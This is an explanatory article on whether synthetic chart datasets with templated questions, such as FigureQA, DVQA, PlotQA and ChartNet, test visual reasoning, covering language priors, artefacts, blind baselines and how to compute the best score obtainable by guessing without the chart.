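# Do synthetic chart datasets with templated questions test visual reasoning?

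## What does it mean to test whether a model can read a chart?

In chart question answering, a model receives a picture of a chart and a question about it, and has to return the answer. Most models used for this today are vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Since 2017, researchers have used programs to build many of the tests for this task. The program, or *generator*, samples data, draws a chart, and writes questions with their answers. These are called *synthetic charts* because a program generated them, rather than someone publishing them to inform a reader. The questions are usually *templated*, which means that the generator fills the slots of a fixed sentence such as "Is X greater than Y?" There is disagreement about what a high score on such a test means, much of it about how a model arrives at its answers.

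### One chart and one question

Take a bar chart with two bars. One has the label "China", the other "South Korea", and the vertical axis shows population. The question is "Is China greater than South Korea?" An honest reading goes roughly like this:

1. Find the words "China" and "South Korea" among the labels.
2. Match each label to its bar.
3. Judge the height of each bar against the axis, having checked which way the axis runs and where it starts. If the bar carries a *data label*, a number that states its value, this step shrinks to reading the number.
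4. Compare the two values. Other questions call for a subtraction, a sum or a count.

Psychologists had a similar list long before anyone tested a vision-language model. Pinker, in *A Theory of Graph Comprehension*, credits the cartographer Jacques Bertin with observing that a graph reader must use the labels to identify what the graph is about, work out which visual dimension stands for which scale, and then convert levels on the visual dimension into levels on the scale. Pinker's example is a bar chart of national product in five countries, where position along the bottom stands for the country and height for the amount. The reader has to see the bars as heights at positions rather than as the jagged outline formed by their tops, which is just as visible but doesn't help.

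Peebles and Cheng (2003), in *Modeling the Effect of Task and Graphical Representation on Response Latency*, compared a step list of this kind with people's eye movements. Participants answered questions such as "gas = 2, oil = ?" from graphs of British offshore production. On an ordinary line graph, the shortest route runs from 2 on the axis to the gas line, then to the oil line at the same year, and back to the axis. The eye movements of the four people they tracked roughly followed the predicted routes, with some departures.

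A model need not read a chart the way a person does. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained a model on questions about professional charts, and the trained version measured the marks with code where the original had judged close calls by eye. Measuring pixels with a script is a good way to read a bar. The useful definition of *visual reasoning* is therefore working out an answer from the positions, lengths, colours and other marks in the image, so that the answer changes when the relevant marks change. This leaves open how the model works internally. The reading does not have to be exact either. Many chart tests use *relaxed accuracy*, which accepts a number within a set margin of the true one, usually 5 per cent.

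### Three ways round the chart

A model can also answer "yes" to the China question, correctly, without doing any of this.

A model can answer some chart questions correctly from their wording alone. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 70 per cent of the "Is X greater than Y?" questions in a test. A model that has learned this can answer "yes" every time and score 70 per cent on them. The tendency of some answers to be right given only the wording of the question is called a *language prior*, and it can arise unintentionally. If a generator asks "Is X the maximum?" about every bar in a five-bar chart, "no" is the right answer four times out of five. To avoid this, Kahou, Michalski and colleagues (2017) discarded questions from *FigureQA*, an early synthetic chart dataset, until each question type had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

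A model can also answer from memory. China has far more people than South Korea, and the model's training text will have stated this many times. What a model has learned about the world in training is its *factual prior*. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same pair of bars and calls the resulting right answer a case of "source ambiguity", because the answer fits both the chart and the facts and so cannot show which of the two the model used.

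A model can also exploit an *artefact*, an accidental regularity left by the way a dataset was made. Suppose the generator sorts its table before drawing each chart, so that the taller bar is always on the left. A model can then answer "the left bar is greater" on every chart in the test and be right each time, without using the heights or the axis.

The sorted bars are a made-up example, but similar artefacts occur in real tests. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, looked for them in two template-based tests of spatial understanding, neither of which uses charts. In VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of rooms, the right answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, when a question asks which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases and a bookcase in none of 42. New questions from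 the same generator have the same regularities, so a model can learn them by training on those questions. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, its score on the test rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so nearly all of the gain was possible without seeing the video.

Answering from the question's wording, recalling facts, and exploiting patterns in the program's output are all *shortcuts*, rules that give right answers on a test but fail once a regularity peculiar to that test is removed. For recalled facts, the regularity is that the charts agree with the world. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which uses it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but do not transfer to harder conditions.

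The simplest check for shortcuts is a *blind baseline*, the score of a model that gets the question but not the image. There are two ways to measure it. One is to give a finished model the questions without the images, which shows what it can already answer from the wording and from memory. The other is to train a text-only model on the dataset's own questions and answers, which shows what it can learn from the templates. Brown and colleagues found that the two methods can give different results. On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge with images, GPT-4o answered 52.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions without the image, yet a smaller text-only model gained almost nothing by training on other questions from the test, so the blind success there came mostly from knowledge. On VSI-Bench, the same training raised the text-only model's score by 17.9 points.

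A low blind baseline, however, does not rule out artefacts in the picture itself. A model that relies on the taller bar standing on the left needs the image and falls to chance without it, as would a model that reads the chart properly. A high blind score has to be compared with what chance would produce. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined MMStar, a general test whose makers had already filtered out questions that language models could answer blind. On 20.2 per cent of its questions, a pool of models was exactly as accurate without the image as with it, but coincidence alone would produce about 17.0 per cent.

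### Why a right answer does not reveal the route

To isolate the difficulty in a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this problem: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three score well on new pictures made in the same way, so testing on more of them can't show which rule the network uses. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to go by position.

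If a chart test draws its training and test charts from the same generator, adding more charts from that generator makes the score more precise but doesn't show how the model reaches its answers.

A model's explanation of its answer is also poor evidence that it used the chart, even if it fluently describes the bars and their heights. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models from late 2025 the questions from six general and medical benchmarks without the images, and did not tell them the images were missing. None of the six is a chart benchmark. The models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy on average, though some of that came from lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. They also described the missing images, and Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and the ones the models wrote when they had the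 images.

Changing the relevant evidence can distinguish reading the chart from the other routes. If the population chart is redrawn as a *counterfactual chart*, with different data that make South Korea's bar taller, the same question has a new answer. A model that reads the chart now answers "no", while one that relies on the question's wording or on memory still answers "yes". Reliance on the drawing program's habit is harder to detect. If the generator sorts the bars again, South Korea moves to the left and the left-bar rule still works, so the redrawn chart has to keep the bars where they were. *CHARTOGRAPHER* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) bases its evaluation on the principle that when the visual evidence changes, the answer should change accordingly.

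Pairs of charts also allow stricter scoring, where a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both charts. If the correct answer to a yes/no question flips between the two charts, a model that ignores them and always gives the same answer has 50 per cent accuracy on individual questions but gets no pairs right. A model that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

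Lee and colleagues point out that a wrong answer on the redrawn chart is also ambiguous. Their example is a bubble chart of the planets with the sizes of Mars and Jupiter swapped. A model that names Jupiter as the larger may have misread the bubbles, or it may have read them correctly but relied on astronomical facts over the chart, which is false. Distinguishing these cases requires a further test of whether the model can read such bubbles at all.

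### When "taller means more" fails

Some rules, such as "the tallest bar shows the largest value", are hard to classify. Most people use this rule without thinking, and it works on ordinary axes. It fails on an inverted axis, which *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) defines as a sorted axis that runs opposite to its default order, for instance with zero at the top. An inverted axis is a standard example of a *misleader*, a design feature that leads readers to a conclusion the data do not support.

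Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, show how much models rely on the rule. They drew the same data twice, once normally and once with a misleading design, and asked ten models the same neutral question about each version. For inverted axes, they used 100 pairs of line charts and asked about the direction and strength of the trend. All ten models' answers shifted by more than chance would explain. In one example, GPT-4o reported a decline when only the axis had been flipped.

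In a test with only ordinary axes, "taller means more" hardly fits the definition of a shortcut, because nearly all published charts have upright axes, not just the ones in that test. But a model that applies the rule without looking at the numbers on the axis has skipped part of step 3, and a test in which every axis runs upwards cannot detect this. Mahbub and colleagues' design also covers the other half of the test of reading, which is that the answer to a question about the data should stay the same when only the drawing changes.

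### Why researchers turned to synthetic images

The worry about shortcuts is older than chart tests, and it explains why the first large ones were synthetic. In the mid-2010s the standard test of visual question answering was VQA, a dataset of questions people had written about photographs. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed how often guessing worked on it. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41 per cent of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39 per cent of those that began "How many". For questions that began "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading the rest of the question scored 87 per cent. This was partly because the question writers could see the photographs, and people tend to ask whether a picture contains a clock tower when it does.

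Their remedy was to find, for as many questions as possible, a second, similar photograph with a different answer. Balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not have been enough. Suppose half the answers in a test are "yes" and half are "no", but one template always gets "yes" and another always gets "no". The overall answer distribution, P(A), is even, but a blind model can still score 100 per cent. The test therefore needs uncertainty in P(A|Q), the distribution of answers given the question.

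On the original photographs, a model that saw only the question scored 48.2 per cent, while the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge scored 60.4 per cent. On the balanced set, without retraining, their scores fell to 41.4 and 54.2 per cent. The question-only model still scored 43.0 per cent after training on the full balanced data, so balancing had weakened the language priors without removing them. Balancing could hardly do more with photographs, because some alternatives, such as a banana that is not yellow, are rarely photographed. Workers searching for a second picture found no suitable one for 22 per cent of the questions.

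*CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) is a dataset of computer-rendered scenes, each with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders. It is named partly after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him. The generator knows where every object is, so it can compute the right answer to a question by running a small program on its own description of the scene. It can reject questions until the answers within each family of templates are close to evenly spread. It can also reject questions that have a shortcut, such as "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" in a scene with only one cube, which a model could answer without finding the sphere. And since the colour of a rendered cube doesn't depend on any fact about the world, a model can't answer from memory. Baselines that saw only the question scored about 12.5 per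 cent on questions with eight possible colours and about 50 per cent on questions with two possible sizes, as expected from chance.

*FigureQA* cites both of these papers among its reasons for using synthetic charts. Soon after, *DVQA* (Kafle, Price and colleagues, 2018) also used synthetic charts, in its case bar charts.

### Two charges against synthetic chart tests

Critics of these tests make two complaints, which are easy to run together.

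One objection is that models can answer the questions without reading the chart. The wording of templated questions may make the answers predictable, the drawing program may leave artefacts that models can exploit, and a model may remember data taken from real tables. If so, the score overstates how well the model reads charts. Researchers can test for this by removing the image, or changing the data in it, and checking how the answers change.

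The other concern is that the charts are too unlike real ones for the score to be meaningful, even if the model gets every answer by reading the marks. Johnson and colleagues raised this about their own dataset, CLEVR, writing that a hand-built system that knew the rules of its world might do well there but would not generalise to real settings. They wanted researchers to use CLEVR alongside other tests. Kahou and colleagues likewise conceded that their figures might lack the richness of those "in the wild". To check for this problem, researchers have to take a model that does well on synthetic charts and try it on charts that people published, because withholding the image cannot reveal it.

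Published charts about well-known countries are realistic, but a model may be able to answer questions about them from memory. DVQA avoids this problem by labeling its bars with common nouns. No model can answer its question "What is the accuracy of algorithm vice on the dataset fear?" from general knowledge, but the question is also unlike anything a working scientist would need to ask. This is a difficulty for test designers, because the arbitrary labels and random values that stop a model from relying on memory also help make the chart unrealistic.

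## How are synthetic charts and templated questions made?

Besides arbitrary labels and random values, whoever writes a chart generator must choose limits on how many bars or lines to draw, a set of colours and fonts, a list of question templates, and a rule for which questions to keep. Any of these choices can create a regularity that a model can exploit. FigureQA and DVQA describe their choices in enough detail that a reader can follow both generators step by step.

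### FigureQA: named colours and yes/no questions

Kahou and colleagues wrote a program that samples the numbers for a chart and passes them to Bokeh, an open-source plotting library, which draws the chart. They modified Bokeh to also record the position of every bar, line and label in the image.

FigureQA has five chart types: vertical bars, horizontal bars, lines, dot-lines (a discontinuous line chart) and pies. A bar chart has two to ten bars, whose heights are uniformly random or roughly follow a straight line or a bell curve. A line chart has two to seven lines of 5 to 20 points each, and each line is straight, straight with added noise, or quadratic. A pie has two to seven slices. Kahou and colleagues tuned these limits by hand to make the figures look natural. FigureQA also randomizes the font size, the figure's proportions, whether it has grid lines, and whether the legend is inside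 or outside the plot.

The charts have no real-world subject. Each bar, line or slice is named after its colour, which comes from a list of 100 named screen colours that stand out against a white background. A tomato-coloured bar is labelled "Tomato" and is called Tomato in the questions. A model that has learned what tomato looks like can therefore find the right bar without reading any labels, which makes the first steps of chart reading easier than they look.

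Kahou and colleagues guarded against one regularity in the colours. They split the 100 colours in half, using one half for vertical bars, lines and pies in the training charts and the other for horizontal bars and dot-lines. The main test set swaps the halves, so the model has seen every colour before but never on that type of chart. Their best model, a Relation Network (a neural network that compares parts of an image in pairs), scored 76.5 per cent on test charts with the training colours and 72.4 per cent on the swapped ones. The two sets did not differ in any way relevant to the questions, so about four points of the score depended on familiar pairings of colour and chart type.

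The questions come from 15 templates, all with yes/no answers. Bar charts and pies share six:

- Is X the minimum?
- Is X the maximum?
- Is X the low median?
- Is X the high median?
- Is X less than Y?
- Is X greater than Y?

The other nine ask which line has the lowest or highest value, which has the smallest or largest area under it, which is smoothest or roughest, whether one line is less than or greater than another, and whether two lines intersect.

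The program computes each answer from the sampled numbers, not from the image. This usually makes no difference, except in questions about smoothness. To measure how rough a line is, the program takes the slope of each segment, finds the absolute change from each slope to the next, and adds up the changes. A straight line scores 0. A line through heights 0, 2, 1 and 3 at equal steps of 1 has slopes of 2, −1 and 2, so its roughness is 3 + 3 = 6. The program can rank two lines even when their roughness differs by too little for a person to see, so an answer can be correct for the data without being visible in the chart. When Kahou and colleagues had their editorial staff answer 16,876 test questions, the staff got 91.2 per cent right overall but only 78.0 per cent of the "smoothest" questions and 79.5 per cent of the "roughest" ones.

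### One chart from start to finish

In a made-up example that follows FigureQA's rules, the program picks a vertical bar chart with five bars and randomly selects five colour names: Aqua, Midnight Blue, Purple, Tomato and Olive. It then samples their heights, say uniformly between 0 and 100, and gets 62, 35, 48, 81 and 17 in that order. Bokeh draws each bar in its own colour, with the names along the bottom.

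Now the program fills the templates. For every template that applies, it writes one question with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Three templates give six questions:

- *Is X the maximum?* Tomato is tallest at 81, so "Is Tomato the maximum?" gets "yes". For the "no" question the program needs any other bar: "Is Aqua the maximum?"
- *Is X the low median?* In order, the heights are 17, 35, 48, 62 and 81. The middle one is Purple, so "Is Purple the low median?" gets "yes" and "Is Olive the low median?" gets "no". (The low and high medians only differ when the number of bars is even and two of them share the middle.)
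- *Is X greater than Y?* "Is Aqua greater than Midnight Blue?" gets "yes", since 62 is more than 35. "Is Olive greater than Purple?" gets "no".

That makes three "yes" answers and three "no" answers. A program that asked every possible question would produce a less balanced set. The answer would be "yes" to one of the five questions about the maximum, one of the five about the low median, and ten of the 20 about ordered pairs of bars. With 12 "yes" answers and 18 "no" answers in total, a model that always answered "no" would score 60 per cent.

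Applying a rule to each chart isn't quite enough to balance "yes" and "no" answers, because some charts can't supply both. If no two lines cross, every "Does X intersect Y?" question has the answer "no". If 1,000 line charts yield 1,000 "no" questions from this template but only 700 "yes" questions, the program discards 300 of the "no" questions. Kahou and colleagues balanced each question type separately in this way, not just the dataset as a whole.

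Even when the answers are balanced, a model can score well using only part of the chart. Suppose the question is "Is X the maximum?", the heights of five bars are sampled uniformly between 0 and 100, and the axis always shows the full range. A model could ignore the other four bars and answer "yes" whenever the named bar is higher than 67. The tallest bar is above 67 about 87 per cent of the time, and a bar picked at random from the other four is below 67 about 80 per cent of the time. The rule is therefore right on about 83 per cent of a balanced set, without comparing any two bars. It also gets both "maximum" questions about the Tomato chart right. A blind baseline would not reveal this shortcut, because it would still score 50 per cent.

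### DVQA: words to read and numbers to find

Kafle and colleagues wanted answers other than "yes" and "no", and labels that a model has to read. They drew only bar charts, using the Python plotting library Matplotlib. For labels they took the 1,000 most frequent nouns in the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English texts. To check whether a model can handle unfamiliar words, they made a second test set with 500 words that never occur in the training charts, though everything else about those charts comes from the same program.

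Each chart has one of three scales. Bars take whole numbers from 1 to 10 on a linear chart and multiples of 10 up to 100 on a percentage chart. On an exponential chart, they range from 1 to 10 billion, and the axis is logarithmic. A small share of charts have negative values or a bar of height zero, which looks like a missing bar. Methani, Ganguly and colleagues (2019) point out in *PlotQA* that because the values are whole numbers from a fixed range, a model can often copy a bar's value from a number printed on the axis. The model has to find the right number, but it rarely has to estimate a height between two printed numbers.

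Kafle and colleagues downloaded a small sample of bar charts from Google's image search and loosely matched its mix of styles in DVQA. Seventy per cent of DVQA's charts have vertical bars, and a fifth have bars filled with a pattern such as stripes or dots. Every style occurs at least 1,000 times in the training data. When labels overlap, the program rotates them by 45 or 90 degrees. It discards the chart if the labels still don't fit or the bars are left with less than half of the image, so models trained on DVQA don't see the cramped charts that people sometimes publish.

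The chart's title sets its supposed subject, and the questions are worded to match. If the title is generic, the question is about the value of a label. If the title mentions algorithms, the same template produces a question about an algorithm's accuracy, and if it mentions sales, a question about how many units of an item were sold. The same set of bars can produce several differently worded questions that take the same steps to answer.

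Methani and colleagues count 26 templates in DVQA, which fall into three groups. *Structure* questions concern the layout, such as how many bars there are or whether they are horizontal. *Data retrieval* questions ask for one item, such as the label of the third bar from the left or the number of units sold in a particular store. *Reasoning* questions combine several items, such as which algorithm has the highest accuracy, how many items sold more than N units, or what two values add up to. Some questions refer to a bar by its colour. To name the colour, the program converts it to a scale that approximates human perception and picks the nearest of 138 standard names.

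Stacked bars are uncommon in DVQA, so the answer to "Does the chart contain stacked bars?" would usually be "no". Kafle and colleagues randomly removed questions until "yes" and "no" were equally common for each yes/no question type. They did something similar for the other structure questions and for two questions about the scale. In the training set, "yes" was the answer to 11.74 per cent of all questions and "no" to 11.73 per cent. But they describe no similar balancing for reasoning questions whose answers are numbers. Counts in a chart with few bars are bound to be small, which helps a model guess the answer without seeing the chart.

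### PlotQA and LEAF-QA: real tables

Using random numbers and nouns from a list limits the questions a generator can produce. Two groups of researchers used published statistics instead, but still drew the charts with a program and generated the questions from templates.

Methani and colleagues collected tables from the World Bank, government sites and other public sources. The tables cover 841 quantities, such as fertility rates and coal production, mostly between 1960 and 2016, with values from 0 to 3.5 quadrillion. The researchers showed 1,400 charts of this data to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, five workers per chart, and collected 7,000 questions. They then sorted these by hand into 74 templates, half of which require reasoning over several values. One of the longer templates is about the number of years (or countries, or cities) in which a quantity is greater than its own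 average. The researchers had told workers to ask complex questions involving several parts of the chart, so the templates may not reflect what a reader of the chart would want to know.

PlotQA's templates took more manual work to fill than "Is X greater than Y?" One table had the heading "Race of students", so the program would have asked in how many cities "the race of the students(%) of Asian" was above average. Annotators rewrote the headings and templates until the questions made sense. PlotQA has 28.9 million questions about 224,377 charts, or roughly 129 per chart. It is by far the largest of the early datasets, but most of its size comes from applying the same 74 templates repeatedly.

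The bigger change was to the answers. Most models of the time chose each answer from a fixed list of about a thousand, called a fixed vocabulary. Even on DVQA, which has only 1,576 different answers, Kafle and colleagues found that a standard model of this kind got 36 per cent of the questions right, and almost none of those whose answer was a label from the chart. PlotQA has 5.7 million different answers, because its templates ask for averages, ratios and differences of decimal numbers. About 81 per cent of its questions have an answer that is neither on such a list nor printed in the chart. Methani and colleagues score numeric answers by relaxed accuracy, and the best existing model they tried scored 7.8 per cent. They concede that the comparison may seem unfair, because a model that can only choose from a list can't answer "13.17", however well it reads the chart. Yes/no questions make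 up less than 4 per cent of PlotQA, so balancing them would have little effect on the dataset as a whole.

*LEAF-QA* (Chaudhry, Shekhar and colleagues, 2020) also started from public tables, including US census results, United Nations trade figures and stock prices. Its program merges and splits the tables, picks columns of similar magnitude, and draws the charts with Matplotlib. It fills missing values with random numbers from a normal distribution fitted to the rest of the column, so some of the charts based on real data contain invented values. The dataset includes chart types that the earlier datasets lacked, such as donut charts and box plots. It also has a small extra test set from sources that don't occur in training, such as tables on tobacco use and solar eclipses.

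To stop models from memorising LEAF-QA's templates, Chaudhry and colleagues used Google Translate to produce three to ten paraphrases of each. Answers can be labels from the chart, the name of the chart type, counts, or common words such as "yes" and "none". The dataset has no questions about values, because different chart types present values in different formats. A model can therefore do well without reading numbers off an axis, as long as it can tell which bar is taller or which slice is bigger.

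In *STL-CQA*, Singh and Shekhar (2020) filled this gap with LEAF-QA++, which has new questions about the same charts. They raised the number of templates from 35 to 75, added questions about values and positions, balanced the common answers, and wrote three to eight paraphrases of each template by hand.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the data | Chart types | Templates | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
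| FigureQA (2017) | 180,000 charts, 2.4 million questions | Random numbers | Vertical and horizontal bar, line, dot-line, pie | 15 | Yes or no |
| DVQA (2018) | 300,000 charts, 3.5 million questions | Random numbers | Bar, including grouped and stacked | 26 | Yes or no, numbers, labels from the chart |
| PlotQA (2019) | 224,377 charts, 28.9 million questions | World Bank, government and other public tables | Vertical and horizontal bar, line, dot-line | 74 | Yes or no, labels and other words, any number |
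| LEAF-QA (2020) | About 250,000 charts, 2 million question-answer pairs | World Bank, UN, census, Indian government and stock-market tables | Grouped and stacked bar, pie, donut, box, line, scatter | 35 | Labels from the chart, chart type, counts, common words |
| LEAF-QA++ (2020) | Same charts, 2.6 million questions | Same as LEAF-QA | Same as LEAF-QA | 75 | Same as LEAF-QA, plus values |

The figures for FigureQA include an extra pair of validation and test sets in which the colours do not swap.

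Real tables make the numbers and labels more varied, but they also bring back the risk that a model has memorized the facts. They don't change how the questions refer to the chart. Singh and Shekhar note that the program copies the chart's wording into the questions, so if a label reads "Gross Domestic Product", the question never uses "GDP". Their model depends on this because it finds the relevant part of the chart by matching strings. They also acknowledge that drawing every chart with the same software introduces a bias.

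### When language models write the charts

Since then, researchers have handed more of the generator's work to language models, though how much varies. In *Effective Training Data Synthesis for Improving MLLM Chart Understanding* (2025), GPT-4o receives a theme such as economics and invents a matching data table, title and labels. The drawing code comes instead from 29 functions, one for each chart type, which the researchers prepared because GPT-4o made mistakes when it had to do everything at once. The numbers and labels now make sense together, unlike "algorithm vice on the dataset fear" in DVQA, but the set of possible drawings is still fixed.

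*In-Depth and In-Breadth* (2025) describes a pipeline in which language models write the plotting scripts too. All the data and scripts share one structure, so any data table works with any script for its chart type. The number of possible charts of each type is therefore the number of tables multiplied by the number of scripts. A text-only model then writes the questions from the raw data, without the chart image, so it can't detect when a line is hidden behind another or two colours are hard to tell apart.

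Kondic, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ChartNet*, gave models almost the whole job. ChartNet is mainly a training set, though it includes a test of 2,000 charts from the same pipeline. Its 1.5 million synthetic charts cover 24 chart types and six plotting libraries. The pipeline starts from 150,000 existing chart images and goes through five steps:

1. A vision-language model looks at an image and writes Python code that roughly reproduces it.
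2. A language model rewrites the code again and again, changing the chart type, the style, the values and the labels.
3. A computer runs the code. About 77 per cent of the scripts work.
4. The vision-language model inspects the resulting images for overlapping text, cropped labels and other defects, and the pipeline drops the charts that fail. It rejects 36.5 per cent of them.
5. Models write a data table, a summary, and a question with a reasoned answer for each remaining chart.

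Only about half of the scripts pass steps 3 and 4. People examined 3,157 charts and found defects that affected readability in 14.9 per cent of charts before filtering and 5.9 per cent after. The filter also discards many charts that people would have found readable.

Step 5 differs most from FigureQA and DVQA, where a short program computes every answer from the data. In ChartNet, one model writes a question about the image and then describes the chart in words, and a second, text-only model reasons from that description to the final answer. The test scores other models by how closely the text of their answers matches the text of this one. The answer key can therefore contain model mistakes that a program wouldn't make when computing the answer to "Is Tomato the maximum?" Kondic and colleagues did have people verify a subset of 96,643 charts with their descriptions and tables. *Do MLLMs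 Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) instead treats the plotting code as the ground truth and has people review all of the synthetic data at the end.

Several fixed choices remain even in ChartNet. The dataset also includes 30,000 published charts, but every synthetic chart descends from one of 150,000 seed images and is limited to what one of six plotting libraries can draw. A single vision-language model writes all the main questions, so its usual phrasing and the kinds of hard question it tends to write recur throughout the set, much as a template would, though they are harder to list. Kondic and colleagues went back to templates for questions about where things are in the image. The plotting code gives the exact position of every axis, legend and bar, and a template can turn that position directly into a correct answer.

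Other researchers still use the older method throughout. In *Do you "see" what I "see"?*, Evans, Naiman and colleagues (2026) built a test of figures with several panels, a common format in scientific papers. Their generator resembles those from 2018. It draws with Matplotlib, samples data from linear relationships, mixtures of bell curves or random distributions, and labels the axes with the 1,000 most frequent words from a collection of scientific papers, occasionally replacing a word with a formula. The program fills question templates and computes most answers, such as the number of panels or the mean of the data, from its stored settings.

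For questions about overall trends, such as whether a line looks linear, Evans and colleagues take the answer from the type of distribution that produced the data. The generator also adds noise, and with enough noise a linear relationship may not look linear. As with FigureQA's smoothness questions, the answers are based on how the data were generated, so a model can be marked wrong for accurately describing the chart.

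## Can the questions be answered without seeing the chart?

A generator follows fixed rules, so anyone who knows them can work out how often each answer will be right before it draws any charts. A model that learns these frequencies can guess without an image. How well guessing works varies a lot between the early datasets. On FigureQA it is no more accurate than a coin flip, while a text-only model answers about a quarter of DVQA's reasoning questions correctly.

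### The best possible blind score

Suppose a model sees only the wording of a question q. Write P(a | q) for the probability that a is the right answer to that question, taken over all the charts the generator might attach to it. The model can't do better than to give the most probable answer every time. Its best possible score on the whole test is therefore

B = the average, over all questions q, of the largest P(a | q).

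Take a made-up test in which 40 per cent of the questions are balanced yes/no questions, 30 per cent ask for a count and 30 per cent ask for a value. A guess at a yes/no question is right half the time. Say that the commonest count is right 30 per cent of the time, and the best guess at a value 10 per cent of the time. Then

B = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.20 + 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.32.

Relaxed accuracy makes it plausible to guess a value correctly ten per cent of the time. If the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the margin is the usual 5 per cent, a model that always answers "95" is right for every value from about 90.5 to 100, which is 9.5 per cent of the charts. Always answering "50" is right only 5 per cent of the time, because the margin is smaller for smaller values.

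A raw score s can be rescaled so that the best blind guesser gets 0 and a perfect reader gets 1:

rescaled score = (s − B) / (1 − B).

On the made-up test, a raw score of 66 per cent becomes (66 − 32) / 68, or 50 per cent. If a model read the chart perfectly for some questions and guessed the rest as well as possible, this would be the share of questions it answered by reading. Real models don't fit this description exactly, because a partly successful reading can still narrow down the guess. Rescaling never changes the ranking of models on a single test, because every score goes through the same formula, but it matters for comparisons between tests, or between types of question with different floors.

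The score of a trained text-only model is an estimate of B. It can be too low because the model may miss a pattern that a better model would find.

### FigureQA and DVQA

Kahou and colleagues trained a small text-only network on FigureQA's questions, which use a vocabulary of only 85 words. It got 50.01 per cent of the test questions right, as the formula predicts. Every answer is "yes" or "no", and they had balanced the two within each template, so the largest P(a | q) is about one half for every question. A model that uses only the wording of FigureQA's questions therefore can't do much better than chance.

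If scores are rescaled so that the 50 per cent floor counts as zero, the Relation Network's 72.4 per cent becomes 45 per cent and the editorial staff's 91.2 per cent becomes 82 per cent. A simpler network that received both the image and the question scored 56.0 per cent overall. On questions about whether two lines intersect, it scored 49.9 per cent, no better than a model would do without the chart.

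DVQA's results are more mixed. Kafle and colleagues tested a model that always answers "yes", one given only the image and one given only the question. The table compares these with two models given both the image and the question. They are a Stacked Attention Network, then a standard model for questions about photographs, and Kafle and colleagues' own model, SANDY, here with a perfect transcript of the chart's text. Scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly on test charts whose labels also occur in the training data.

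| Model | Structure | Data retrieval | Reasoning | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 41.1 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Image only | 60.1 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 14.8 |
| Question only | 44.0 | 9.8 | 25.9 | 21.1 |
| Stacked Attention Network | 94.7 | 18.8 | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| SANDY | 96.5 | 65.4 | 44.0 | 56.5 |

Balancing the answers worked for structure questions. "Yes" and "no" are each correct for 41 per cent of them, so guessing between the two would score 41 per cent, and the question-only model scored only 3 points higher.

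The image-only model's score of 60 per cent is more surprising, because the model isn't given the question and so has to give the same answer to every question about a chart. It probably scores this well because the answers for one chart are correlated. If a chart has plain vertical bars, "no" is the right answer to whether the bars are horizontal, whether they are stacked and whether any values are negative. Kafle and colleagues balanced the answers to each question type across the dataset, but most of the answers for a single chart can still be the same.

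Data retrieval questions are hard to guess. About 15 per cent of them have yes/no answers, and guessing right on half of those accounts for most of the question-only model's 9.8 per cent accuracy. It got less than 3 per cent of the others right. Across all of DVQA, it was right 0.1 per cent of the time when the answer was a label from the chart.

DVQA's reasoning questions are the main ones that can be answered without seeing the chart. Random guessing on the yes/no questions would earn about 8 points, but the question-only model scored 25.9, so it must have correctly guessed roughly a fifth of the questions with other answers. These guesses distort comparisons within the dataset. On raw scores, the Stacked Attention Network appears twice as good at reasoning (37.3 per cent) as at looking up a value (18.8 per cent). When the scores are rescaled so that the question-only model's score on each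 question type counts as zero, the figures are 15 and 10 per cent, so much of the apparent gap comes from guessing.

Kafle, Shrestha and colleagues (2019) reviewed FigureQA and DVQA in *Answering Questions about Data Visualizations using Efficient Bimodal Fusion*. They concluded that a model must use the image and question together, because blind models did so badly. That conclusion is fair for FigureQA, but it overstates how much DVQA's reasoning questions depend on the chart.

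### Why arithmetic can make guessing easier

The questions that need the most steps are the easiest to guess, because combining several random values tends to produce answers that cluster.

A question that takes more steps to answer from a chart can be easier to guess without it, as DVQA's rules for linear charts show. Suppose a chart has five bars, each equally likely to take any whole number from 1 to 10. If the question asks for the value of one bar, any guess is right 10 per cent of the time. One of DVQA's reasoning templates asks for the difference between the largest and smallest values, which requires a person to find two bars, read both and subtract. The answer "7" is right 21 per cent of the time, because the largest value is usually near the top of the range and the smallest near the bottom.

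The problem is worse for questions that ask for a count. Another template asks how many items sold more than N units. If N is 8, each bar has a one in five chance of qualifying, and the answer "1" is right 41 per cent of the time. If N is 2, the best guess is "4", which is also right 41 per cent of the time. A model can read N in the question, so it can pick the best guess without seeing the chart. Balancing "yes" and "no" answers doesn't fix this. A designer would have to choose the thresholds, or discard questions, so that each count came up about equally often for each value of N.

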